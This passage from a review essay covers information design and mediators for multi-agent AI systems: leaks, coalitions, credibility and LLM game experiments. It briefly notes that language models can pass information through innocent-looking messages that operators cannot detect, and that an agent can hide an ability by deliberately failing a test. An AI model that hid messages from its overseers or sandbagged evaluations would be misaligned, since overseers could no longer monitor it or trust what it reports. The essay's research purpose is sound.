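If the designer's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the best policy groups the favourable states under one message and reveals each unfavourable state exactly. A perfectly rational agent wouldn't act in any unfavourable state, whatever the designer said there, but a noisy agent sometimes will. Suppose two unfavourable states are equally likely, and acting loses the agent 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The agent's odds of acting are even when the expected loss is zero and fall by a factor of e for every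 unit of loss. If the agent can't tell the two states apart, it expects to lose 3 and acts 5% of the time. If the designer reveals the state, the agent acts 27% of the time in the first and 0.7% in the second, an average of 14%.

Feng and colleagues proved that the best policy of this form for a perfectly rational agent gets at least half of the best possible payoff, however noisy the agent is. If the designer's payoff depends on the state, however, and the designer doesn't know how noisy the agent is, no policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even with only two states. The payoff of a designer concerned with safety usually does depend on the state, since the designer wants agents to act in some states and hold back in others.

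A plan can be robust even without a general guarantee. Suppose that in the two-route game the odds of an agent taking the costlier route fall by a factor of e for every 0.1 of extra expected cost. Then about 9% of the agents who hear "B" take A, and the average cost rises from 0.875 to 0.90.

### Planning for the worst case

If the mediator doesn't know the agents' beliefs, it can choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the beliefs they might hold. Svetlana Kosterina studied this approach when the designer knows only that the agent's prior belongs to some set. For example, a drug company may know only that the regulator thinks a drug is at least fairly likely to meet some safety standard. De Clippel and Zhang's method also covers a designer who expects agents' beliefs to be close to correct and plans for the worst of those beliefs.

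In the two-route game, suppose the mediator knows only that q is at least 0.1. It can send 76% of the agents to A in the good state and none in the bad one. They obey for every q in that range, so the average cost is always 0.91. No other plan has a better guarantee, because 0.91 is the best the mediator could do even if it knew that q was 0.1. The drawback is that the average cost is 0.91 instead of 0.875 if the agents' beliefs turn out to be accurate.

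The guarantee gets worse as the mediator allows for more extreme beliefs. To guard against every q above zero, the mediator has to send everyone to A in the good state, which amounts to full disclosure and gives a cost of 1. The mediator can therefore benefit from withholding information only if it knows something about the agents' beliefs.

Another approach is to minimise regret, the gap between what the designer gets from the agents and what it could have got with an accurate model of them. In the example above, the cautious plan's regret is never more than about 0.035. This approach also requires some knowledge of the agents. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Yakov Babichenko and others that a designer that knows nothing about an agent's payoffs can't guarantee any useful limit on its regret.

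### When the mediator has to ask about goals

Agents with different owners will often want different things, and the mediator may have to ask each agent what it wants. The mediator's plan then has to be a communication equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by lying to the mediator or disobeying it.

Suppose half the agents in the two-route game are in a hurry and count B's cost as 1.1, while the other half count it as 1. In the good state, the mediator would like to send the hurried half to A. But the patient agents also want the faster road, so they would all claim to be in a hurry. If the mediator sends half the agents to A in the good state and none in the bad one, agents report honestly only if both answers give them the same chance of being sent to A. The mediator therefore can't use the answers to decide whom to send and has to choose at random, which makes the average cost 0.9125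 instead of 0.90.

The designer has to check honesty and obedience together, because an agent may gain by lying and then disobeying even when it would gain from neither alone. Suppose a few repair crews also want to be on A only when there has been an accident. The mediator tells a crew to take A in the bad state and B in the good one. A commuter who pretended to be a crew and followed this advice would have an average loss of 1.25, compared with 0.875 for an honest commuter, so lying alone doesn't help. An honest commuter doesn't gain by disobeying either. But a commuter who pretends to be a crew and then does the opposite of what it hears takes A only when the road is good, which reduces its average loss to 0.75.

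Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2023), in *Coordination via Selling Information*, analysed these double deviations in a model where a data provider sells advice to competing firms. They found mechanisms under which firms could not gain by lying alone or disobeying alone, but could gain by doing both. They also worked out the most profitable double deviation in their model, which shows what a mediator has to rule out.

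*The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) measures how much welfare can be lost when a mediator can't verify what players report. It covers games where each player's payoff equals what their action adds to total welfare, and an action adds less when others have already done similar things, as when volunteers choose among tasks. If the mediator can verify reports, some equilibrium always reaches the best possible welfare, but if it can't, even the best equilibrium reaches only 80% of that in some games. Without a mediator, the best equilibrium can reach as little as 63% when players' private information is independent. When that information is correlated, the percentage can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of players.

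A mediator that can verify reports can also do more harm. Fujii studied a broader class of games in which each player gets at least what it adds to total welfare. If private information is independent and players could lie, the worst equilibrium still has at least half of the best possible welfare. With verified reports, it can be as low as 44%. Because the mediator no longer has to persuade players to tell the truth, it can bring about more good outcomes, but also more bad ones if it is malicious or careless.

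### Limiting the influence of any one report

In a large population, a mediator can leave agents little to gain from lying by limiting how much any one agent's report affects the others. Kearns, Pai and colleagues built mediators that need no prior over the agents' goals in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015). Their work assumes that one agent's action can change another agent's payoff only slightly.

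The obvious design, in which a mediator collects everyone's goals, computes an equilibrium and tells each agent its part, can fail even in a huge population. By misreporting its goals or declining to take part, a single agent may cause the mediator to compute a completely different equilibrium, which that agent may prefer.

Kearns and colleagues prevent this with a form of differential privacy, a technique designed to protect individuals' data. They add controlled randomness to the computation so that changing one agent's report barely changes the distribution of recommendations to all the others. An agent's own recommendation can still depend heavily on its own report. An agent that lies therefore barely changes how the others behave, but gets advice suited to goals it doesn't have.

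If the mediator can verify agents' reports, the method works in any large game with private goals and leads to an approximate correlated equilibrium. Without verification, Kearns and colleagues prove the result for congestion games, where the mediator computes an approximate Nash equilibrium. In both cases, taking part and obeying the mediator is close to the best choice for each agent whatever the others' goals are, and the possible gain from doing anything else approaches zero as the population grows.

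The mediator can't choose which equilibrium the agents reach, though, and Kearns and colleagues show that strong guarantees about total welfare are computationally intractable in general. The mediator also targets an equilibrium of the game where everyone's goals are known, and in crowd games with a convex potential, the theorem by Koessler and colleagues rules out any improvement on those equilibria. Privacy gets agents to report honestly, but it doesn't produce the gain that came from hiding the state.

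A mediator may also be able to learn agents' goals without asking. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the mediator starts without knowing how much players could gain by deviating. It estimates those gains over many rounds and uses the estimates to compute recommendations. The errors in the outcome depend on how accurate the estimates are and how well the mediator's learning algorithms perform. The mediator must know the probabilities of chance events, so this approach handles unknown goals but not a wrong prior.

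### Frameworks for AI agents

Two recent papers adapt these ideas to AI agents whose goals, abilities and beliefs are uncertain. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes an agent by the actions it can take, its payoffs, its belief about the state and the information it will receive. The designer and the agent may disagree about how likely each state is, as long as the agent doesn't rule out any state the designer thinks possible. The agent's incentives depend on its own belief, but the designer judges the outcome using the designer's belief.

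An agent can hide an ability, for example by deliberately failing a test, but can't fake one it lacks. In one example, the agents' goals are biased by an unknown amount, and the designer tests the agents' abilities before deciding which actions to permit. If the more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. If they are more biased, testing is useless, and the designer should permit every agent the same actions.

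With several agents, the designer can reward each one for how well its report predicts what the others are like. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can then achieve any outcome, as long as agents with different characteristics have different beliefs about one another. The result relies on rewards that the designer can make as large as it wants without giving anything up, like the scores developers use in training. An operator who can only send messages to other companies' agents can't offer such rewards.

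Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to agents who report and act repeatedly, and whose beliefs, goals and abilities can change over time. An agent reports, then receives more private information, then acts, possibly unobserved. The designer has to ensure that, given the agent's own beliefs, no combination of false reports and later disobedience looks better to the agent than honesty and obedience. Tian proves that the designer can still consider only mechanisms in which agents report honestly and follow recommendations. This guarantees only partial implementation, meaning that the intended behavior is one equilibrium but there may be others.

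Tian also finds a weakness in rewarding agents for predicting one another. If characteristics vary continuously, a small lie can bring a gain proportional to its size, while the usual quadratic penalty is proportional to its square. A lie of size 0.01 can then bring a gain on the scale of 0.01 and a penalty on the scale of 0.0001, so agents can still benefit from small lies.

Both frameworks let the designer use rewards or permissions as well as information, which gives the designer more power than a pure mediator has. Their results are theorems about agents who optimise, and they don't show how closely any existing AI agent fits that description.

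### Do people and language models follow recommendations?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people follow a mediator's advice when it is in their interest and they expect others to follow it too. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) gave people playing chicken private recommendations drawn from a distribution they knew. People reliably followed the advice only when it formed a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by disobeying if the others obeyed, and gave them higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria. They didn't reliably follow advice that met only one of these conditions, so satisfying the theory's obedience condition was not enough.

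Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, studied why people disobey recommendations. Subjects playing a version of chicken were reluctant to follow some recommendations when facing other people, but followed them when facing robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. This suggests that subjects disobeyed because they were unsure what the other player would do, rather than because they were concerned about fairness.

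The same doubt arises in the earlier game of chicken, where a driver told to dare gets 7 if the other driver yields as told and 0 if it doesn't. Daring is better only if the driver thinks the other will obey at least two thirds of the time. A mediator therefore has to convince each agent that the others will obey, which may be difficult when they run on different models and belong to different owners.

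No published experiment appears to give language models private recommendations from a correlated equilibrium and measure how often they obey. The mediators in *CoopEval* come fairly close, but they play on behalf of agents who delegate to them instead of giving advice. They also have to play the same action for everyone who delegates, so they couldn't carry out the plan for chicken, where one driver often has to yield while the other dares.

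*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how language models play games. The researchers collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5.x models. In their version of correlated equilibrium, players can miss some gains from disobeying a recommended action, up to a limit for each player and action. The model predicts the most random outcome within those limits. Overall, it fitted games between AI agents better than quantal response, which assumes that players randomise independently. Quantal response did better in games that paired humans with AI agents, but the researchers had built those data by combining the two sides' choices as if they were independent.

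The better fit is weak evidence that language models would follow a mediator's recommendations, because the models received none. The new model is also very flexible. In a game with two players and two actions each, it has four adjustable limits to fit a pattern of play that only three numbers describe. Zhao and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which even strong models sometimes failed to update their beliefs or choose the action with the highest payoff, though those results may not hold for current models.

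## What happens when agents learn what was withheld, or cannot trust the mediator?

In the two-route game, the mediator cuts the average cost from 1 to 7/8 by letting only half of the agents know when A is good. The other half hear "B", which is also what everyone hears after an accident. If all the agents compare recommendations, they see some "A"s when A is good and none after an accident, so everyone learns the state. They then all take A whenever it is good, and the average cost returns to 1.

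Smaller leaks destroy part of the gain. Let y be the share of agents who know the state is good when it is good. If y is at least 1/2, those agents take A, the rest take B, and the average cost is 1 − y(1 − y)/2. Suppose each agent sees the recommendation of one other agent, chosen at random. In the good state, half of the agents told "B" then see an "A" and switch, so y rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the average cost rises to 0.91. If each agent sees three other recommendations, the average cost is 0.97.

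Agents have good reason to talk. An agent on A who tells one friend saves that friend half a unit and adds no noticeable delay for anyone. But if every agent on A does this, A fills up and nobody saves anything.

A mediator that knows how much the agents talk can adjust its recommendations. If each agent sees one other recommendation, the mediator can limit the share told to take A in the good state to 29%. Half of the agents then learn that the state is good, and the average cost is 7/8 again. If agents share messages only within small closed teams, the mediator can send everyone in a team the same message. Neither remedy works once messages reach everybody.

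### Other ways to find out

Agents may learn what was withheld without talking to each other. Road A is half full in the good state and empty in the bad one, so anyone who can see the traffic can work out the state. In a marketplace for AI agents, a public record of completed deals could reveal just as much. Researchers have also found that language models can pass information to each other through messages that look innocent, so an operator can't rule out leaks by reading what the agents write.

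Some agents may have their own data. If at most half do, the mediator can keep the average cost at 7/8 by telling fewer of the others to take A. If 80% have the data, the lowest average cost it can achieve is 0.92.

Repeated play can also reveal the state if road conditions stay the same for several days, because an agent told "B" can try A. It expects to lose 1/6 on the first day, since A costs it 7/6 on average. One time in three it finds that A is good and saves 1/2 on each later day. The experiment is worthwhile if conditions last at least three days and the other agents keep obeying. If conditions change independently every day, an agent learns nothing about today from yesterday's trip.

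A rival could sell agents the true state for, say, 0.05 per trip. Agents would subscribe until 90% of them knew the state, because knowing it would then save only 0.05 per trip. Every agent's average cost, including any fee, would return to 1.

Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, studied a subtler form of competition, in which several principals deal with the same agents. Each principal can privately tell an agent how that principal will make its decisions. These principals have more power than a pure mediator because they make decisions themselves.

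In one example, two principals have opposite interests, and without private disclosures the agents can hold one of them to its lowest possible payoff. That principal can avoid this by telling a single agent how it will decide, without telling the others. The informed agent's interests then match the principal's, so it stops helping to keep the principal's payoff low. An equilibrium that is stable without private disclosures can therefore break down when a principal can make them.

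In another example, one principal gives each agent a signal that is meaningless alone but reveals the principal's decision when combined with the others. The agents pass these signals to the other principal, so the two principals can coordinate without contacting each other. Attar and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use shared retailers to collude in this way. They also prove that a principal facing competitors should ask each agent both what it knows itself and what the other principals told it.

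### Messages that spread through a network

More communication among agents doesn't always weaken the sender of the messages. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives the example of a company that needs at least five of nine clients to adopt its software. The software is good with probability 1/3, and a client adopts it if they believe that probability is at least 1/2.

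The company recommends good software to everyone. If the software is bad, the company can persuade each client at most half the time, or an average of 4.5 of the nine clients. It needs only five, so by persuading either exactly five or none, it can succeed 90% of the time. Its overall chance of success, whether the software is good or bad, is 14/15, or about 93%.

| Who sees whose messages | Links | Company's chance of success |
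|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone else's | 0 | 93% |
| Four pairs share, one client is alone | 4 | 89% |
| Each client sees two neighbours' messages in a ring | 9 | 93% |
| Everyone sees everything | 36 | 67% |

Two clients who share their messages make the same choice. With four pairs, the company can get exactly five adopters only by including the lone client, whom it can persuade only half the time. Otherwise it has to persuade six. In the ring, it can again persuade exactly five at a time, even though the ring has more than twice as many links. Kerman and colleagues found similar reversals in broader families of networks, including hierarchies with opinion leaders. The extra links make the clients worse off because the company wants to sell its software whether or not it is good.

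These results assume that clients see their neighbours' messages but don't pass them on, whereas AI agents can easily forward what they read. *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) describes work by Simone Galperti and Jacopo Perego in which information travels along every path in the network. If a path leads from each agent to every other, all private messages become public.

A sender can also design its messages to survive leaks, but it gives up some benefit by doing so. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example in which a seller sends private recommendations to three buyers. One buyer is so sceptical that the seller can recommend a bad product to that buyer only one time in a thousand. The best private plan always recommends a good product to all three, so if the sceptic reveals having been told not to buy, the other two know that the product is bad.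 The seller's expected profit from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002.

To prevent this, the seller can randomly advise each buyer against a good product half the time, so that a leaked "don't buy" no longer proves that the product is bad. It must also cut how often it recommends bad products to a quarter of the previous rate. Its expected profit from a bad product is then 0.22, even if one message leaks.

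The sender's loss grows with the number of leaked messages, k, that each agent may see. If each additional agent who acts is worth more to the sender than the last, the sender's payoff may have to fall by a factor that grows like 2ᵏ but never exceeds the number of agents. With a thousand agents, roughly ten leaks each can make private messages no better than public ones. If each additional agent is worth less than the last, the factor grows only in proportion to k. Random leaks usually do less damage than the worst possible leaks.

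### Agents who don't take part

Some agents may never receive the mediator's messages. In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, Zhu and Savla (2020) studied networks where a fixed share of drivers get recommendations and the rest choose a route using only their prior and their knowledge of the mediator's policy.

The two-route game shows why the kind of message the mediator sends matters. In the table, the mediator either makes the best private recommendations or broadcasts the true state to the agents it can reach.

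| Share of agents reached | Average cost with private recommendations | Average cost with the state broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.875 | 1 |

The mediator needs to reach only half of the agents. It can then send that half to A in the good state, and the others have no reason to leave B, just as when it told the state to a random half. A broadcast does just as well until it reaches half of the agents, then gets worse as more hear it.

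Zhu and Savla proved that with private recommendations, the lowest achievable total travel time never rises as more drivers take part, because the mediator can always tell new participants to do what they would have done without a recommendation. The proof covers parallel roads and policies that assign one flow to each state. In their simulations, total travel time under the best public signal sometimes rose as more drivers received the signal.

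The mediator has to know how many agents are listening. If it expected to reach half of them and told everyone it reached to take A in the good state, but actually reached them all, the average cost would be 1.

### Groups that deviate together

A group of agents can still pool their messages and disobey together, even when the obedience condition holds. Suppose a tenth of the agents in the two-route game do this. In the good state, some of them have heard "A", so the whole group takes A at a cost of 0.55. Averaged over both states, the group's cost falls from 0.875 to about 0.78, and everyone else's rises to 0.89. If all the agents form such groups, the average cost returns to 1.

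*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) defines a strong correlated equilibrium as a plan in which no group can pool its recommendations and respond in a way that benefits every member. The mediator's plan fails this test because, before the recommendations arrive, every member of a small group expects to gain from pooling them and responding together.

Once the recommendations arrive, however, an agent told "A" would rather not share its recommendation, because the group's extra traffic would slow it down. So the group has to agree in advance to share, and enforce the agreement. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) draws a similar distinction between groups of up to k agents that deviate if every member gains on average and more cautious groups that deviate only if every member gains whatever its private information turns out to be. If a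 recommendation counts as private information, the mediator's plan is safe from small cautious groups but not from those that act on average gains.

In many games, no plan can deter every group of players from deviating. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Either player can therefore gain by defecting alone when both are cooperating, and if both are defecting, they gain by switching to cooperation together.

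They therefore look for the plan that minimises the largest average gain any player or group could get by deviating. That gain is 0.4 whether both players cooperate or both defect. A mediator can reduce it to 0.1 by tossing a coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates. But finding the most stable plan is computationally hard in general, and their algorithm is efficient only when the pattern of who affects whom is fairly simple.

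### How do language models respond to false reports?

Agents that share information may also receive false information. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Groups of up to five copies of one model played a stag hunt, in which each agent chose Stag or Hare. Hare always had a payoff of 2, while Stag had a payoff of 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 otherwise.

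The agents chose in turn, and each could see the earlier agents' reported choices and one-sentence justifications. The researchers secretly designated some agents as corrupted. Whenever a corrupted agent chose, the software reversed its choice in both the shared record and the game, and had the model write a new justification to match. The other agents didn't know about the reversals, although the researchers had instructed them to consider whether they trusted the others.

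The researchers compared success under the agents' original choices with success after the reversals, in five-agent games where at least three agents had to choose Stag.

| Corrupted agents | Success based on original choices | Success after reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse therefore came directly from the software reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one Stag is left. The honest agents also became less willing to choose Stag as corruption increased, but this change was much smaller. With four corrupted agents, the honest agent averaged 1.44, when always choosing Hare would have given it 2. It would have averaged 3.03 if the software had carried out everyone's original choices.

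The agents' choices tracked the reports they saw. Agents were 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when the record showed only Stag choices than when it showed none. When most agents were corrupted, the false record predicted honest agents' choices better than the true record did. Simple rules that took every report at face value, or nearly so, matched about 83% to 85% of their choices.

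These figures don't isolate the effect of false messages, because the software changed the actions too. The five-agent games also had no comparison group without corruption. Still, the agents' reliance on the record suggests that anyone who controls it could influence them considerably.

### Will the mediator keep to its policy?

The theory assumes that the mediator commits to a policy before it learns the state and then follows it. In the two-route game, a mediator that wants to minimise the average cost has no reason to depart from its policy, because that policy is already best in each state.

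That changes if the accident adds a delay of 1.1 instead of 1.5. The mediator has to promise to send 68% of the agents to A in the good state so that the others will trust "B". Once it sees the good state, it prefers to send only half. Agents who expect this will trust "B" less. Even in an equilibrium where they still respond to the mediator, about 22% of those who hear "B" take A anyway, and the average cost rises from 0.89 to 0.91.

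Outsiders can often count a mediator's messages even if they can't check each one. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender can't gain by changing which message goes with which state while keeping how often each message is sent overall the same.

In one example, 30% of a seller's used cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller promises to pass every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60% of the cars pass and half of those are good. But the seller would rather keep the good cars. It can secretly fail all of them and pass more bad ones, while still passing 60% overall. Buyers expect this, so the seller can't credibly give them any useful information, and no cars sell.

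A school that grades students for employers can use the same policy credibly. It gains more from placing a good student than a weak one, so swapping their grades would hurt it. Counting messages is therefore enough when the sender and the receiver both benefit more from acting in the same states, or when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state.

A sender may also run tests in secret and reveal only the results it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs equilibria where the receiver anticipates this and the outcome is the same as if the sender had committed to a policy. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that, in a common class of settings, the sender can always match the payoff it would get with commitment only if its best policy leads to credible beliefs, meaning beliefs the sender wouldn't want to change by revealing more. The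 government in the earlier investment example meets this requirement, because a firm told to stay out knows for certain that conditions are bad, and a firm told to invest is already doing what the government wants.

A mediator that has private information when it chooses its policy faces a further problem, because its choice may reveal what it knows. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) describes a promoter of a new technology that knows which of two situations it is in. In situation 1, which has probability 3/4, it mainly wants a certain agent to adopt the technology, and in situation 2 it mainly wants that agent not to. The best plan it could choose before learning its situation gives it a payoff of 1 in situation 1 and 0 in situation 2, or 3/4 on average.

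Once the promoter knows its situation, it may prefer to say nothing. If the agent takes silence as a sign of situation 2, the agent adopts, which is worth 3 to the promoter in situation 1. If the agent takes silence as a sign of situation 1, it doesn't adopt, which is worth 1 to the promoter in situation 2. However the agent interprets silence, the promoter would rather be silent in at least one situation, so the plan isn't credible. The promoter can then get only 1/4 on average, the same as without any communication. Koessler and Skreta prove that a plan is credible only if the agents could respond to a departure from it by forming some belief that makes silence no better for the promoter than the plan in any situation.

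### Misuse and the case for an open policy

The methods that lead agents to a good equilibrium can also lead them to a bad one. In the earlier example of three agents deciding whether to adopt a protocol, numbered invitations lead all three to adopt it 67% of the time when the state is weak, and each then loses 0.9. Across both states, each agent gains 0.15 on average, compared with 0.45 if they knew the state. Similarly, a platform that uses a promised bonus to steer agents to one of two message formats can just as easily pick the one that favours its own customers.

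How much harm a hijacked mediator can do in the two-route game depends on what the agents know about its policy.

| What the agents know | Worst average cost |
|---|---|
| The mediator's real policy | 1 |
| Only how many agents hear each message each day | 1.25 |
| Nothing, but they trust the mediator | 1.75 |

Agents who know the real policy can always take B at a cost of 1, so the mediator can at most take away their gain. If they know only the daily counts, the mediator can send everyone to B in the good state and half of them to A in the bad one. The counts look normal, but the agents on A incur a cost of 2 instead of the 1/2 they expected. If the agents trust the mediator blindly, it can send them all to A after an accident.

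Even an open policy gives less protection in games without a safe option like B. *The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium in games where a limited number of players choose among shared facilities. If costs rise linearly with crowding, a mediator can't make the worst case worse. If costs rise more and more slowly, a mediator can increase the worst-case cost by at most a factor of four. But if costs rise faster and faster, that factor can grow exponentially with the number of players. This doesn't contradict the theorem about very large crowds, because a single player in these games can sharply change the others' costs.

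There is therefore a strong case for publishing the policy while keeping individual messages private. Publication doesn't reduce the gain, because the 7/8 in the two-route game was calculated for agents who know the policy. Agents also need to know the policy to judge whether they should obey. But publication makes it easier for a group to work out what it could gain by pooling messages, and it doesn't protect outsiders, such as the customers who paid more in the market-entry example.

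Agents also need a way to check that the mediator follows its published policy. The mediator could release each day's messages and road conditions after the trips are over, which would reveal nothing about the next day if conditions change independently. But if an accident blocks the road for weeks, the mediator has to withhold its records until the road clears, and the agents have to trust it until then.

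## What have experiments found when AI agents are shown more or less?

Most of the theory assumes that agents work out their best choice from whatever they know. To see how language models behave, researchers have changed what the models see while keeping the rules and payoffs fixed. Two large studies from November 2026 did this. One varied how much agents saw of each other's past actions, and the other varied how much they knew about each other's preferences.

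### Seeing what other agents have done

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Sepehr Ilami and Babak Heydari ran 1,080 episodes across six games, each episode with ten agents playing for 20 rounds. All agents used the same small open model, qwen2.5:7b, with the same instructions, and they could not send messages. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the group's total contribution. After the first round, the researchers added observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. With all 90 possible links in place, every agent could see the past actions of every other agent.

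The scores below are group totals, with each round counting 5% less than the one before.

| Game | What each agent chooses | No links | 25 links | 70 links | 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option | A safe 10, or pay 8 to try an option that turns out to be worth 24 | 1,823 | 1,976 | 2,014 | 2,031 |
| Guess the sum | A number from 0 to 50, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −7,545 | −6,239 | −5,665 |
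| Stag hunt | A safe 12, or a stag worth 20 if all ten hunt it and 0 otherwise | 2,082 | 1,857 | 2,411 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pool | 9,299 | 8,735 | 6,204 | 5,514 |
| Threshold | How many of 20 tokens to put in a project that pays nothing until it has 800 | 3,628 | 3,482 | 3,572 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Stay home for 1, or go out for 10 if fewer than seven go and −2 otherwise | 192 | 196 | 154 | 125 |

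In the first three games, the choice each agent finds attractive is broadly good for the group. More links helped in two of them and had no clear effect in the stag hunt, where the agents coordinated fairly well without links. In the last three, agents can gain at the group's expense by free-riding or crowding the bar, and more links lowered the score overall.

The largest loss was in the public-goods game, where each token an agent contributes returns half a token to that agent and five tokens to the group as a whole. The group scored highest with no links between agents, and 41% lower when every agent saw all the others. The payoffs imply that the average contribution fell from about 13 tokens to about 6.

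In the threshold game, the average score fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, rose to 3,572 with 70, and then fell to 2,793 with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that visibility spreads free-riding in this game but also helps agents work together towards the threshold. Scores varied much more from run to run at middling numbers of links, so the dip may not be at exactly 40 links.

### Why did visibility hurt?

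Ilami and Heydari's explanation is that agents imitate the agents they can see. They tested this by comparing how each agent changed its action with what the agents in its view had just done. In the public-goods game, when those agents had contributed one token more on average, the observer's next contribution was about 0.38 tokens higher, after allowing for its own last contribution. Agents out of view had almost no effect. They found similar copying in every game except the crowded bar, where agents moved slightly away from what they saw.

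Copying could spread generosity as easily as selfishness, but in these episodes it mostly spread low contributions. That result depends on the model as well as the game. In a single round of the public-goods game, an agent earns most by keeping all its tokens, whatever the others do, so perfectly selfish agents would contribute nothing in that round under any information policy. The model in these episodes scored high without links because it was more generous than that. If it had free-ridden from the start, links could have lowered its score only slightly.

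The crowded bar shows how different observation links are from a mediator's recommendations. If the ten agents had always stayed home, they would have scored about 128, slightly more than they did with full visibility. The best possible score, about 821, requires exactly six agents to go each round, which a mediator could achieve by telling six to go and four to stay. An agent told to stay would have no reason to disobey, because as the seventh to arrive it would get −2 instead of 1.

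### Does it matter who sees whom?

Ilami and Heydari also varied the pattern of links while keeping their number at 40. In one pattern, a few agents had many more links than the rest. In another, called a barbell, the agents formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The other two were more evenly mixed.

The pattern made little difference in the first three games. In the other three, the barbell network had the lowest average score of the four, and the network with a few well-connected agents had the highest. The barbell's score was 13% lower than the best network's in the threshold game, 30% lower in the public-goods game and 33% lower in the crowded bar.

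Evolutionary game theory would suggest the opposite, because clusters can protect cooperators, who earn more when they mostly meet each other and are then copied by others. The agents in this experiment couldn't copy the most successful players because they never saw anyone else's payoffs. Ilami and Heydari think each cluster instead reinforced its own bad habits, with too little contact with the rest of the group to correct them.

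That explanation is plausible but not well established. Every agent still saw the summary of the whole group's results, so the clusters weren't really isolated. The researchers also point out that several features of the network changed together across only four patterns. In the threshold game, networks with 40 randomly placed links averaged 3,057, no better than the barbell's 3,110.

The evidence for the wider finding is also limited. Ilami and Heydari used one small model, ran each setting 12 times, and had only one congestion game. They adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs so that information could make a difference, which is reasonable for an experiment but means the effects may be larger than in a typical game. With three games on each side, even a perfect split between helpful and harmful visibility would arise by chance one time in 20. They also compared releasing the same amount of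 information early and late, and found no difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Misjudging the agents out of sight

Limited visibility can also distort what an agent believes about the agents it can't see. In *The Architecture of Illusion*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) model this with agents that reason to different depths. A level-0 agent chooses at random. A level-k agent assumes everyone else reasons less deeply than it does and responds to the mix of lower levels it thinks it faces.

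If f(h) is the true share of agents at level h, a level-k agent believes that the share is proportional to

pᵏ⁻ʰ f(h), for h below k,

where p is between 0 and 1 and measures how widely the agent can see. At p = 1, it sees the true mix of lower levels. As p falls, it sees mostly agents just below its own level and takes them to be typical.

For example, suppose the levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5. A level-3 agent with a full view would think 31% of the others are at level 2. With p at 1/2, it would think 53% are. Even the most sophisticated agents end up believing the average level is close to 1.5/p, which here is 3, twice the true average.

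A designer can use this mistake. In contests where agents try harder against opponents they think are sophisticated, a narrow view increases total effort. A competition website might therefore show people only the rivals ranked near them, so that the best competitors don't notice how weak most of the field is. If the designer wants agents to choose similar actions, Ebrahimi and colleagues find that a wide view is better, because it brings their beliefs closer together.

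These results depend on agents not realising that their view is skewed. An agent that knew the designer's policy and reasoned by Bayes's rule would correct for the skew. The improvement in the sum-guessing game fits the prediction that a wide view helps coordination, but copying would explain it equally well.

### Changing what agents see as they play

The links in Ilami and Heydari's experiment stayed fixed after the first round. In *Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a governing program that decided at every step what each agent saw, without changing the payoffs or who played whom. They rewarded the program for raising the agents' total score.

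An earlier version of the work, *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024), gives detailed results for 20 agents running on Llama 3 70B, which is now several generations old. Neighbours on a random network played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. After the first round, the governor chose one of three levels of information for each agent. The researchers compared the governor with policies that always used the same level.

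| What agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the governor chose | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves, plus their own and their neighbours' cooperation records | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves, plus their own and their opponent's cooperation records | 11% | 4% |

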